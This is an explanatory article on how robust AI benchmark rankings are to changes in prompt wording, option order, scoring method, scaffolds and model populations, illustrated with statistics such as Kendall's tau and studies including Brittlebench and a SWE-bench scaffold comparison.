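# Robustness of AI benchmark rankings to changes in test format, conditions and population

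## What is a benchmark ranking, and when does a change of test reorder it?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, on which researchers compare AI models. Every model answers every item, a scoring rule turns each answer into a number (usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong), and the average of those numbers is the model's score. Sorting the models by score produces a ranking, and a web page that publishes the ranking is a leaderboard. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from law to astronomy. Others cover programming, office work, or safety properties such as refusing to help with a crime.

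A benchmark ranking comes from one version of a test. If the researchers had removed the answer options, allowed a calculator or written different questions, the models might have ranked in a different order. This matters because most leaderboard readers want to know which model will do better on their own questions, with their own users and software. Those questions, users and conditions make up the ranking's target use.

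### From answers to an order

The raw result of a benchmark is a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a record in each cell of whether the answer was right. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* that school exams produce the same kind of table. A model's score is the average of its row. That average treats every item as equally informative about the ability being tested, an assumption that Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, find in nearly all current AI evaluations. It also hides which items a model failed. Two models can both score 80% while failing entirely different items, and a new version of the test with more items of the kind only one of them fails will then give them different scores.

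Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, distinguish static leaderboards, which rank models on fixed items, from arena-based ones, which rank them by human votes. On Arena, the largest arena-based leaderboard, visitors see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A statistical model much like the Elo system in chess then converts the wins and losses into ratings. A change in who votes is therefore a change of test.

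A model's rank depends on other models' scores as well as its own. Its rank can therefore change while its score stays the same, because the scores of the models ranked near it have moved. It can also lose ten points and keep its rank if those models lose ten as well. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of tests in which one AI model grades the answers of others, notes that unstable scores reduce confidence in a conclusion, whereas a reversed ranking contradicts it.

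### Who relies on the order

Much of the business around leaderboards depends on rank alone. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, June 2026) reported that every major lab used Arena and that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (Lance!, 2026) reported that by mid-August traders had also traded more than $8.7 million on the prediction market Kalshi over which company would have the best AI at the end of 2026, and that Kalshi uses the Arena ranking to settle the question.

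The leaders in that contest are close together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists Anthropic at 1,503 rating points in March 2026, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481. On the usual Elo scale, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI corresponds to winning about 53 of every 100 votes between them, so a modest change in who votes or what they vote on could put another company first.

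It is less clear how far ordinary users follow the ranking. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who work across the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers. Most struggled to connect a benchmark score with their own use of a model. They also said that raw scores would incline them to pick the top scorer and pass over models that might do equally well in practice and better suit the city's other values. The eight computer scientists whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed distrusted leaderboards but still used them as rough aids. Seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. Both samples are small, but the Amsterdam interviews suggest that people who find a score hard to interpret may rely on the rank instead.

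### Format, conditions and population

A test can change in its format, in its conditions or in the populations from which it samples.

Format covers an item's wording, the order of its options, whether it is multiple choice or free answer, and how the answer is scored. For example, if an item on the capital of Australia lists four options, a model with only partial knowledge can find the answer by elimination. Without options, the model has to produce "Canberra" unaided, and a strict scoring rule may mark "Canberra, ACT" as wrong.

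Conditions are the circumstances of the test run, such as the software, the tools, the time limit, the company that hosts the model, or the budget of tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). Two pieces of software need separate names. The harness presents the items to the model and scores its answers. The scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory or several steps in which to work. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, argue that the score of an agent, a model that acts through such a program, belongs to the pair of model and scaffold and never to the model alone. (Their own word for the scaffold is "agent harness".)

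Jo and Wilson write a model's result on an item as the sum of its underlying ability on that item, separate shifts due to phrasing, settings and context, and random error. Only the random error averages away over repeated runs, because the other shifts recur whenever the phrasing, settings and context stay the same.

Population means the larger group for which a sample stands, and a benchmark samples from more than one:

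- **Questions.** The items stand for all the questions that the authors might have asked. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that models change places when researchers draw items in different proportions from the same pool.
- **People.** Somebody writes the prompts, and on many leaderboards somebody judges the answers. Voters on Arena need not want what nurses or tax officials want.
- **Models.** With a plain average of correct answers, adding a third model cannot alter which of two others is ahead. It can when the score itself depends on the field. *The One-Word Census* (2026) scores models by how unusual their answers are among those of 105 models, and there an adjustment for sibling models moved GPT-5.6 Sol from 25th place to 17th.

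Findings from one sample of models may also not apply to others. For example, a change of format that preserves the ranking of small open models may still reorder the largest commercial ones.

In practice, several things often change at once. A researcher who turns a multiple-choice test into a free-answer test has to drop items such as "Which of the following is false?", which make no sense without their options. This changes both the format and the sample of questions, and either could reorder the models.

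### Equal losses and unequal losses

Suppose two models take a multiple-choice test and then the same test with free answers. The table gives two possible outcomes for the free-answer version, and the average score falls by 12 points in both.

| | Multiple choice | Free answer, equal losses | Free answer, unequal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84% | 72% | 66% |
| Model B | 80% | 68% | 74% |
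| Leader | A by 4 points | A by 4 points | B by 8 points |

With equal losses the free-answer test is harder, and nothing else has changed. With unequal losses Model A falls by 18 points and Model B by only 6, and the order reverses. Statisticians call this an interaction: a change of test that affects some models more than others. A simple equation separates the parts:

*score = model effect + test effect + interaction + noise*

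Each model or test effect is the difference between the average for that model or test and the average of all the scores. In the unequal case, the overall average is 76, using the multiple-choice column and the last column. Model A averages 75 over the two tests and Model B 77, so their model effects are −1 and +1. The multiple-choice test averages 82 and the free-answer test 70, so the test effects are +6 and −6. If only these effects mattered, Model A would score 76 − 1 + 6 = 81 on multiple choice. It scored 84, and the extra 3 points are the interaction, ignoring noise. On free answers it would score 69 but scored 66, an interaction of −3. Model B has the same interactions with the signs reversed.

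Only the interaction between model and test can reorder two models. Both take the same test, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the test effect. This leaves the difference in model effects, which is the same on every test, and the difference in interactions, which can vary between tests. *AI Cartography* (2026) states the general rule that, across a set of benchmarks, only the components that interact with the benchmark change a model's rank from one benchmark to the next. The same logic holds for single items. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) excludes from its scores the effect that an item has on all models in common.

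An interaction can change the gap between two models without changing their order. If a change of test halves every score, Model A falls from 84% to 42% and Model B from 80% to 40%, so Model A loses more points but still leads. The order reverses only if the change lowers the leader's score relative to the runner-up's by more than the original gap. Models with close scores are therefore the easiest to reorder. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, prompt wording shifted overall scores by only about 14% of the spread between models, yet on one of the benchmark's measures some models moved by as many as 10 places out of 15. Counting places exaggerates such a change, so the score gaps are worth checking too.

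The last term, noise, is the variation between repeated runs of the same model on the same test. It arises because language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next. One run per combination of model and test is not enough to separate noise from interaction. Wang, Zhao and Ding ran each combination in their study three times, and attributed 12% of the variation in scores to the interaction between model and scaffold and 18% to differences between runs. *SafetyRepro* (2026) applies a similar split to alignment benchmarks, which test whether models behave as their developers intend.

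### Kendall's tau and Kendall's W

To say how much of an order survived a change, researchers mostly use Kendall's tau. It works on pairs of models. Suppose that one test ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D. Four models form six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Both tests agree on which model is ahead in five of the pairs and disagree on BC. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

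*tau = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67*

Identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite rankings give −1, and values near 0 mean that the first ranking is little help in guessing the second. When there are no ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − tau)/2, which makes the number easier to picture. A tau of 0.90 sounds close to perfect. Among 50 models, which form 1,225 pairs, it means that about 61 pairs have changed order. (A common variant, tau-b, corrects for ties.)

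Tau gives every pair of models equal weight, so a swap between first and second place lowers it as much as a swap between 49th and 50th. A buyer who wants the best model cares only about the swap at the top.

Kendall's W measures agreement among three or more rankings. It is calculated by adding up each model's places across all the rankings and measuring how far apart the totals are. If every test produces the same order, the totals are as far apart as possible and W is 1. If all the totals are equal, W is 0. This happens, for example, when three tests rank three models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, because each model has one first, one second and one third place. W cannot be negative, because three rankings cannot all be opposites of one another.

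### Sampling error and fragility

A ranking depends partly on chance even if nobody changes the test, because the items are a sample. An equally good sample from the same population of questions would have given slightly different scores. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For items marked right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of items.

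If two models score 80% and 82% on 1,000 items, their standard errors are 1.26 and 1.21 percentage points. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.75 points. The 2-point gap is then about 1.1 standard errors, well short of the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require to rule out chance.

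That calculation ignores that both models answered the same items. Comparing them item by item usually gives a more precise estimate of the gap, because models tend to find the same questions hard. Suppose that both models were right on 780 items and both wrong on 160, that only the weaker one was right on 20, and that only the stronger one was right on 40. The whole gap then comes from the 60 items on which they disagree, its standard error falls to 0.77 points, and the same 2 points equal 2.6 standard errors. Real pairs of models often disagree on more items than that. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs and offers the rule of thumb that the paired standard error of a gap is roughly the standard error of one model's score. By that rule the gap here is about 1.6 standard errors, which is more than the 1.1 from the unpaired calculation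 but still not conclusive.

Questions that come in groups, such as ten about one passage, carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions, so treating them as independent makes the standard error too small. Miller found that accounting for the grouping made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark.

More items of the same kind shrink the sampling error but do not reduce an interaction. With 10,000 items and the same scores, the gap would be 3.6 standard errors even without pairing. In the table above, a million more multiple-choice items would establish beyond doubt that Model A is better at multiple choice, but Model B would still score higher on free answers. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analyses a case of this in benchmarks graded by an AI judge. The judge's bias towards particular models contributes an error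 term that does not depend on the number of items, so only more judges or a better way of judging can reduce it. A ranking is fragile when a reasonable change of test would reverse it in this way, and an ordinary confidence interval does not reveal this. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) acknowledges that intervals computed over all the questions and prompts in a benchmark offer a narrow view that rarely matches what readers want to conclude.

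### Two ideas from the testing of people

Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, has dealt with these problems in human exams for more than a century. In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) recommend that AI evaluators borrow its standards of reliability (repeated measurements give consistent results) and validity (the test measures what its designers meant it to measure). Researchers have since borrowed some psychometric tools too.

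Item response theory is a statistical model that estimates test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, a test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the chance rises as ability exceeds difficulty. Fuller versions allow some items to separate strong from weak test-takers more sharply than others. Jo and Wilson point out that this can affect rankings, because two models with the same percentage of correct answers can receive different ability estimates if their errors fall on different items.

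Differential item functioning (DIF) is an item-level interaction in which an item is easier for one group than for another of equal overall ability. A word problem about cricket, for example, may be easier for pupils in Mumbai than for pupils in Chicago who are equally good at mathematics. For AI models, the groups can be families, such as Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for items that favour one family over another. They caution that such an item need not be unfair, since the difference may reflect a real strength that their estimate of overall ability missed. When they rescored five benchmarks using only the half of the items with the least DIF, the overall order changed little, with tau-b between 0.90 and 0.95. But on four of the benchmarks, between 31% and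 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other changed places.

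## Do capability rankings survive a change in how questions are presented and scored?

A change of format leaves the models and the knowledge that each question requires as they were, so if the ranking changes, the cause is the presentation, the scoring or chance. The size of the effect differs enormously between studies. In one, rewording a benchmark reversed only one or two pairs among 23 models. In another, a different prompt and scoring rule produced an order unrelated to the original. Most of this difference depends on what the researchers changed, how close the models' scores were to begin with, and how the software read the answers. (Tools, token budgets and hosting companies also matter, but those are conditions, and the next section covers them.)

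### Wording

Two models with the same knowledge can score differently when questions are reworded. Benchmark questions circulate on the internet, so one model may have been trained on the original wording and do worse when it changes. A typo or stray space also changes how a word is split into tokens, and some models handle the unusual tokens better than others.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on three benchmarks: MMLU, SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage) and AMEGA (open questions about medical cases). The models had from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. An AI model rewrote every item twice, once replacing words with synonyms and once keeping the words but changing the syntax, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one. The table gives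 Kendall's tau between the original ranking and the ranking on each rewritten version.

| Benchmark | Questions | Tau with synonyms | Tau with new syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15,858 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | 135 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Twenty-three models form 253 pairs, so a tau of 0.99 means that one or two pairs changed order, and 0.87 means about 16. Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards for complex tasks are brittle. But the differences in tau could also come from the number of questions. Rewording makes some answers flip more or less at random, and those flips average out much better over 15,858 questions than over 1,000 or 135. The SQuAD scores were also close enough for small changes to reorder the models. On one of its measures, eight of the 23 models started within a single point of one another.

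The synonyms lowered MMLU scores by 7.7 points on average, but the effect varied widely across models. GPT-5-Nano lost 10.2 points, while the smallest Gemma model gained 0.3. The ranking barely changed, because the models that lost least were mostly the weakest, and their original scores were far too low for them to overtake the others. A model that scores near the level of guessing also has little room to fall. Some synonyms changed the meaning of the question. In one item about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, "hierarchy of needs" became "ladder of necessities", which might make a psychology student hesitate too.

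Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made messier changes. They added typos, merged or split words, put quotation marks or blank lines around the question, told the model to adopt a persona, or had another model paraphrase the text. To check that the questions stayed answerable, they had an AI judge examine 2,400 items with the riskiest alterations, such as typos and deleted words. The judge found that only five had lost crucial information. Applying a single change to a single benchmark altered the ranking of six open-weight models (models anyone can download) from the Llama and Qwen families in 63% of cases.

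That percentage counts a swap between two near-tied neighbours the same as a fall from first place to last. Romanou and colleagues also report Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like tau but is based on how far each model moves. With six models, one swap between neighbours gives 0.94. Extra spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, so the ranking typically changed by one or two such swaps. Blank lines before and after the question gave 0.63, a much larger reshuffle. Some of the swaps are probably noise, since the researchers ran each combination only once.

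Two of their changes show that the ranking depends on whether models lose similar numbers of points. Typos lowered each of the six models' averages on six multiple-choice benchmarks by between 7 and 9.4 points, and the order on that average stayed the same. Quotation marks around the question lowered the score of Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model by 16.5 points and that of its 4-billion-parameter model by only 7.2, so the larger model went from leading by 2.8 points to trailing by 6.5.

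### Option order and labels

When a model cannot tell which option is right, its guesses tend to favour a particular position or letter. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers and chooses A for all the rest. If a quarter of the correct answers are at A, it scores 40% plus a quarter of the remaining 60%, or 55%. If all the correct answers are moved to A, it scores 100%, while a model that does not favour A gains nothing from the change.

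The best-known early evidence comes from *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024), which tested 11 open-weight models of that period. One experiment moved every correct MMLU answer to the same position. With all the correct answers at A, Llama2-7b rose from 41.8% to 66.4% and went from last place to first. With all of them at D, it scored 23.4%, about the same as random guessing. Real benchmarks don't put every correct answer in one position, but the experiment clearly shows that Llama2-7b favored some answer positions over others.

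Ordinary shuffling of the answer options is a fairer test. Some MMLU questions have options such as "All of the above", which make no sense in another position, so Alzahrani and colleagues first edited the questions in three subjects by hand to make the options work in any order. When they shuffled the options, 12 of the 55 pairs of models changed order, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.564 between the rankings before and after shuffling. Yi-6b fell from third place to ninth, while the top two models kept their places.

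Chance probably explains some of those reversals. The three subjects contain only about 300 questions, so a score of 40% has a standard error of 2.8 points. Seven of the 11 models had started within 7 points of one another. Chance is less likely to explain Yi-6b's loss of 8.3 points. The model also dropped to seventh or eighth place on the full benchmark when the researchers replaced the letters A to D with rare symbols. They suspect that Yi-6b had adapted to the benchmark's usual style, but they could not check this without its training data.

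### Examples in the prompt

Many benchmarks put a few solved examples before the question, which researchers call few-shot prompting (zero-shot prompting has none). The examples show a model what kind of answer to give, so they help most when a model would otherwise misunderstand the format. They can also lower scores. In *Brittlebench*, examples lowered the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.5% to 33.1% and raised that of Llama 3.3 70B from 66.4% to 67.7%. The six models nevertheless stayed in the same order when ranked by their average on the multiple-choice benchmarks.

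Examples also made the rankings steadier under other changes. Romanou and colleagues tested 15 alterations with and without examples, and the rank correlation was higher with examples for 14 of them. For typos, it rose from 0.82 to 0.95. Blank lines still disrupted the rankings, with a correlation of 0.74 even with examples.

The content of the examples seems to matter less. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced them with trivial questions, or with questions from other subjects, and found no drastic change in the ranking. Small edits to the instruction, such as changing "Answer:" to "Correct Answer:", also had little effect. Changes to the options and the scoring changed the ranking far more.

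### Multiple choice, free answers and option likelihoods

Removing the answer options lowers the scores of models with partial knowledge more than those of models that can answer without them. It can also favour models that write in the style the scoring software is designed to recognise.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues compared two models on the two free-answer benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model scored 65% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 54%. With stray characters around the question, Qwen fell to 20% and Llama only to 49%, so Qwen went from leading by 11 points to trailing by 29. Romanou and colleagues attribute the fall to unstable reasoning, although the score alone doesn't show whether a model got the arithmetic wrong or the software failed to read its answer. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, split and misspelt words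 brought both models below 2%, because the models copied broken words from the prompt into their code, which then would not run.

Even with options, an evaluator has to choose how to read the answer. The first method lets the model write a reply, which software then searches for a letter. The alternative uses likelihoods. A language model works by giving a probability to every possible next token, so the software can skip the reply and compare the probabilities of the candidate answers. Alzahrani and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing this:

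- **Symbol scoring** shows the question with its options and compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D.
- **Cloze scoring** shows the question without the options. It then measures how probable the full text of each option would be as a continuation.
- **Hybrid scoring** shows the options, as symbol scoring does, but compares the probabilities of their full text.

A longer option has more tokens, and multiplying more probabilities together gives a smaller number. Cloze and hybrid scoring usually correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities:

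*option score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L*

Here *L* is the number of tokens in the option, and *p₁* to *p_L* are the probabilities of those tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it.

Each method rewards something besides knowledge. Symbol scoring rewards a lack of bias towards particular letters. Cloze scoring favours common phrasing, because an unusually worded correct answer can have a lower probability than a familiar wrong one. It may also disadvantage chat models, which are trained to reply to a user rather than continue a bare line of text. Alzahrani and colleagues recommend hybrid scoring, which showed less bias than symbol scoring, but say it does not make rankings fully robust either.

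### The fragility grid

Most of these studies change one feature and look at the scores. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, changed several at once and tracked each answer. He tested 12 open-weight models on the same 3,679 four-option items from four benchmarks (ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA) under 26 configurations. In 24 of them, which combined four prompt formats with six option orders, the model wrote its answer. The other two used cloze scoring, where option order cannot matter because the prompt does not list the options. Parupudi argues that an honest evaluator could defend any of the 26.

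The resulting record, which Parupudi calls a fragility grid, shows whether each model answered each item correctly under each configuration. An item is robust for a model if the model gets it right all 26 times or wrong all 26 times, and fragile otherwise.

From this grid he derives an accuracy band for every model. The lower end is the share of items the model got right under all 26 configurations, and the upper end is the share it got right under at least one. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 88% under the reference configuration, which labels the options with letters and keeps their original order. Its band runs from 4% to 98%. Its scores under individual configurations covered a narrower but still wide range, from 31% to 89%.

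The ranking also changed. Tau between the reference ranking and the others averaged 0.42, so changing the configuration reversed the order of about 19 of the 66 model pairs on average. The lowest tau was −0.09. Models with closer scores were more likely to swap places, but the size of the gap predicted this only imperfectly. Two Qwen models 5.2 points apart swapped places in only one configuration, while Qwen3-4B lost its 4.8-point lead over a small Gemma model in 12 configurations.

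Parupudi also counted the models that came first under at least one configuration. There were four:

| Prompt format | Configurations | Winner | Lead, in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters ("A.") | 6 | Gemma 4 31B in all 6 | 158–206 |
| Letters in parentheses ("(A)") | 6 | Gemma 4 31B in all 6 | 187–240 |
| Digits ("1.") | 6 | Qwen3-14B in all 6 | 91–292 |
| Letters with a longer instruction | 6 | Gemma 4 31B in 4, Qwen3-14B in 2 | 7–27 |
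| Cloze scoring, no options shown | 2 | Llama 3.3 70B in 1, Mixtral 8x7B in 1 | 1 and 3 |

For each pair of neighbouring models in the reference ranking, Parupudi separated the items that were robust for both models from those that were fragile for at least one. The two models always scored the same or nearly the same on the robust items. Fragile items accounted for 95.7% of the average gap between neighbours, and Parupudi concludes that the robust items do not support the leaderboard's order.

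### Testing the grid's conclusions

Being correct under all 26 configurations is a demanding standard, and each added configuration makes it stricter. If a model had a 95% chance of answering an item correctly under each configuration, independently of the others, its chance of being right all 26 times would be 0.95 to the power of 26, or 26%. The top of the band, which requires only one correct answer, is too lenient, because a model guessing at random among four options would be right at least once in 26 attempts 99.9% of the time. Real configurations resemble one another, so the distortion is smaller in practice, but some of the gap between 4% and 98% comes from the number of attempts.

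Parupudi's 95.7% is almost exactly the share of the gap that would fall on fragile items if the gap were spread evenly over the benchmark. An item counts as fragile for a pair if either model flips on it, so only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 items are robust, depending on the pair. For the ten pairs that had a gap, fragile items made up 95.8% of the benchmark on average.

Parupudi also gives a higher pooled figure, 99.7%, which adds up the items from all the pairs before dividing. So the models agree on robust items more than an even spread would predict. But the definition makes such agreement very likely, because a robust item separates two models only if one is right all 26 times and the other is wrong all 26 times. If the better model answers an item correctly 95% of the time and the weaker one 85% of the time, the weaker model would almost never be wrong in all 26 attempts, so the item would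 almost never count as a robust difference. Parupudi accepts that a smaller grid, with more robust items, might separate some of the pairs. He also says that his results do not show that the models are equally capable.

The count of four possible winners depends on including cloze scoring and TruthfulQA. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B won only under cloze scoring, by one item and three items respectively. Excluding those two configurations, on the view that cloze scoring is unsuitable for chat models, leaves two winners. Excluding only TruthfulQA leaves three.

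Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-14B won the other 24 configurations between them, 18 by at least 91 items and six by 7 to 27. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of a gap at these scores is about 26 to 30 items, so the 18 larger leads are well beyond sampling error, but the six smaller ones are not. The winner changed when the prompt labelled the options with digits, under every option order. Shuffling the options alone never displaced Gemma 4 31B in the two simplest letter formats. For these models, the labels and the wording around them affected first place much more than option order, which evaluators usually take care to fix.

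Parupudi's own comparison supports the same conclusion, but Parupudi attributes the largest effect to the scoring method. The 12 models averaged 75% under the reference configuration. On average, they answered 60% of items correctly under every one of the six option orders, 40% under every one of the four prompt formats, and 31% under the reference method and both cloze versions. However, the cloze prompts also hide the options, so part of the apparent scoring effect may come from models having to judge an answer without seeing the alternatives.

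### Shortened benchmarks

Running thousands of items is expensive, so researchers have looked for small subsets that give the same ranking. One common approach uses item response theory to select the items that best separate strong models from weak ones, normally under a single format.

In Parupudi's grid, the most discriminating items were also more fragile. On average, the 100 most discriminating items flipped for 96% of the models, compared with 85% for the whole benchmark, and the correlation between discrimination and fragility was 0.28. Some relation is expected, because an item that every model always gets right can neither separate models nor flip.

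Choosing discriminating items instead of random ones had a modest practical effect. Four models could win with all 3,679 items, compared with an average of 5.1 with 100 random items and 5.7 with 100 discriminating items. Most of the extra instability therefore came from using fewer items, which added 1.1 possible winners, while the choice of items added 0.6. A subset that reproduces a ranking in one format may still fail to reproduce it in another, so it is worth testing a shortened benchmark in several formats.

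### How much comes from rigid scoring?

Many of these effects could come from scoring software that fails to recognize correct answers. If the correct answer is B and a model writes "the second option", software that looks only for "B" marks the response wrong. The ranking then partly measures how closely each model follows the expected answer format.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this explanation with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 versions of each prompt. They scored the answers first by conventional rules and then with an AI judge, which used the question and the correct answer to decide whether the model's reply meant the same as the correct answer. The table shows how well rankings of the same four open-weight models agreed across the 12 prompts, measured by average Spearman correlation.

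| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On ARC-Challenge, almost all the instability disappeared. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, the rankings of all seven models were steady under both scoring methods, at 0.96. The conventional scoring there used software that recognizes equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5, so careful rules can evidently work as well as a judge.

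The GPQA result limits the argument, since a correlation of 0.50 among four models means their order still changes often. Human graders confirmed that wording affected some of the answers themselves. They marked one model's answers to 50 GPQA questions under all 12 prompts, and only 52% of the questions got the same verdict under every prompt, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge.

The multiple-choice comparison also changed the form of the answer as well as the strictness of the scoring. The conventional method used the likelihood a model assigned to each option, whereas the judge scored a written reply, so some of the improvement may come from letting the models write. A judge can also introduce errors, including the bias towards particular models that Anand describes. Hua and colleagues checked for this by comparing two judges on ARC-Challenge, and the scores barely differed. That is reassuring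 for questions with a known answer, where the judge only has to match the reply to that answer.

Rigid scoring probably contributed to the other results too. In *Brittlebench*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 11% when the prompt contained examples and quotation marks surrounded the question. Random guessing would have scored roughly 20% to 25%, so the software must often have found no usable answer. Parupudi allowed only eight tokens for a reply and marked it wrong if his software found no letter or digit. The software also converted replies to capitals before checking them, so it could mistake the article "a" for option A. He recorded how often replies were unreadable but did not separate them from wrong answers in his ranking, so it is unclear whether Qwen3-14B beat Gemma 4 31B on digit-labelled questions because it knew more or because more of its replies were readable.

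Whether this makes the ranking wrong depends on how the model will be used. A person would understand the reply "the second option", but a program that needs a single digit could not use it, so a strict score is more relevant to a company that runs such a program.

### Newer models

Alzahrani and colleagues tested models that are now long out of date, and findings about language models can quickly stop being true. On November 2, 2026, Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University published a study that retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) reports that most had disappeared or become much weaker within 15 months of publication. Turner's examples include miscounted letters and invented references, but not rankings. The study is a good reason to doubt that format effects are still as large as older work found, but it does not show that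 they have disappeared.

Rankings could also stay fragile even if scores become steadier. Competition can leave the leading models so close in score that their order reverses when a change in presentation or scoring affects one slightly more than another.

Evidence on more recent models is mixed. Gemma 4 31B, from the newest family in Parupudi's grid, was the best model under the reference configuration and had the widest range of scores. Romanou and colleagues also tested two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, but left them out of the 63% figure. Typos lowered Claude's average by 4.3 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Claude stayed ahead on the average of the six multiple-choice benchmarks under all 15 alterations, by 2.7 to 10 points. GPT-5 ran at its minimum reasoning setting, so the comparison may understate its usual robustness.

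When Romanou and colleagues had Claude work through the questions step by step, its accuracy rose, but three word-level changes still lowered it by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning.

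## Do capability rankings survive a change in the tools, software and budget of the test run?

Agent benchmarks leave more choices to the evaluator than multiple-choice exams do, including which scaffold to use. In most studies that ran several models under several scaffolds, the best and worst models kept their ranks, while models with similar scores swapped places. The exceptions are cases in which a model works badly with a particular piece of software, which can drop it from first place to last.

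### One bug repair, from model to score

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and change requests from open-source projects. For each one, the model has to write a patch, which is then graded with the project's own test suite (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). For example, if a bug report describes a calendar program that crashes on 29 February, the model has to change the code to fix the crash.

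The scaffold, which most of these studies call a "harness", sends the model the bug report, its own instructions and a list of tools. In the versions that *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested, the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line, while Anthropic's Claude Code adds tools for searching and editing files and sends about 20 times as much introductory text. The request goes to a provider, the company whose computers run the model. The provider applies the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. It also limits the length of the reply and, for many models, applies an effort setting that affects how much the model reasons before answering.

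The model might reply with a command to search the code for "February". The scaffold runs the command in a sealed copy of the project and returns the output, and the model chooses its next step. A hard repair can take more than 100 steps. If the conversation grows longer than the model can read at once, Claude Code condenses the earlier part, whereas mini-SWE-agent stops. A run can also end when it reaches its time or step limit. After the run, the harness applies the patch and runs the tests. If the model had several attempts, the evaluator can report either the average result or the best one.

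### Scaffolds

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, measured how much the scaffold affects scores on SWE-bench Verified, using models from late 2025. Changing the scaffold shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, by up to 15.

The range on the public leaderboard is wider still. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found that entries pairing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with nine different scaffolds scored from 33.6% to 63.4%. By comparison, the top thirty entries span 8.8 points. The scaffold does not explain the whole 29.8-point range, because different teams submitted the entries at different times, and three entries with the same named scaffold and model differed by as much as 23 points.

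These figures do not show whether models change rank, because that requires testing several models under each of several scaffolds. Liu and Han ran seven models under three scaffolds and repeated most of the runs with nothing changed. The table gives the average share of 45 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model solved.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
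| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81% | 82% | 84% |
| HY4-Preview | 52% | 56% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52% | 46% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49% | 49% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 42% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44% | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23% | 31% | 24% |

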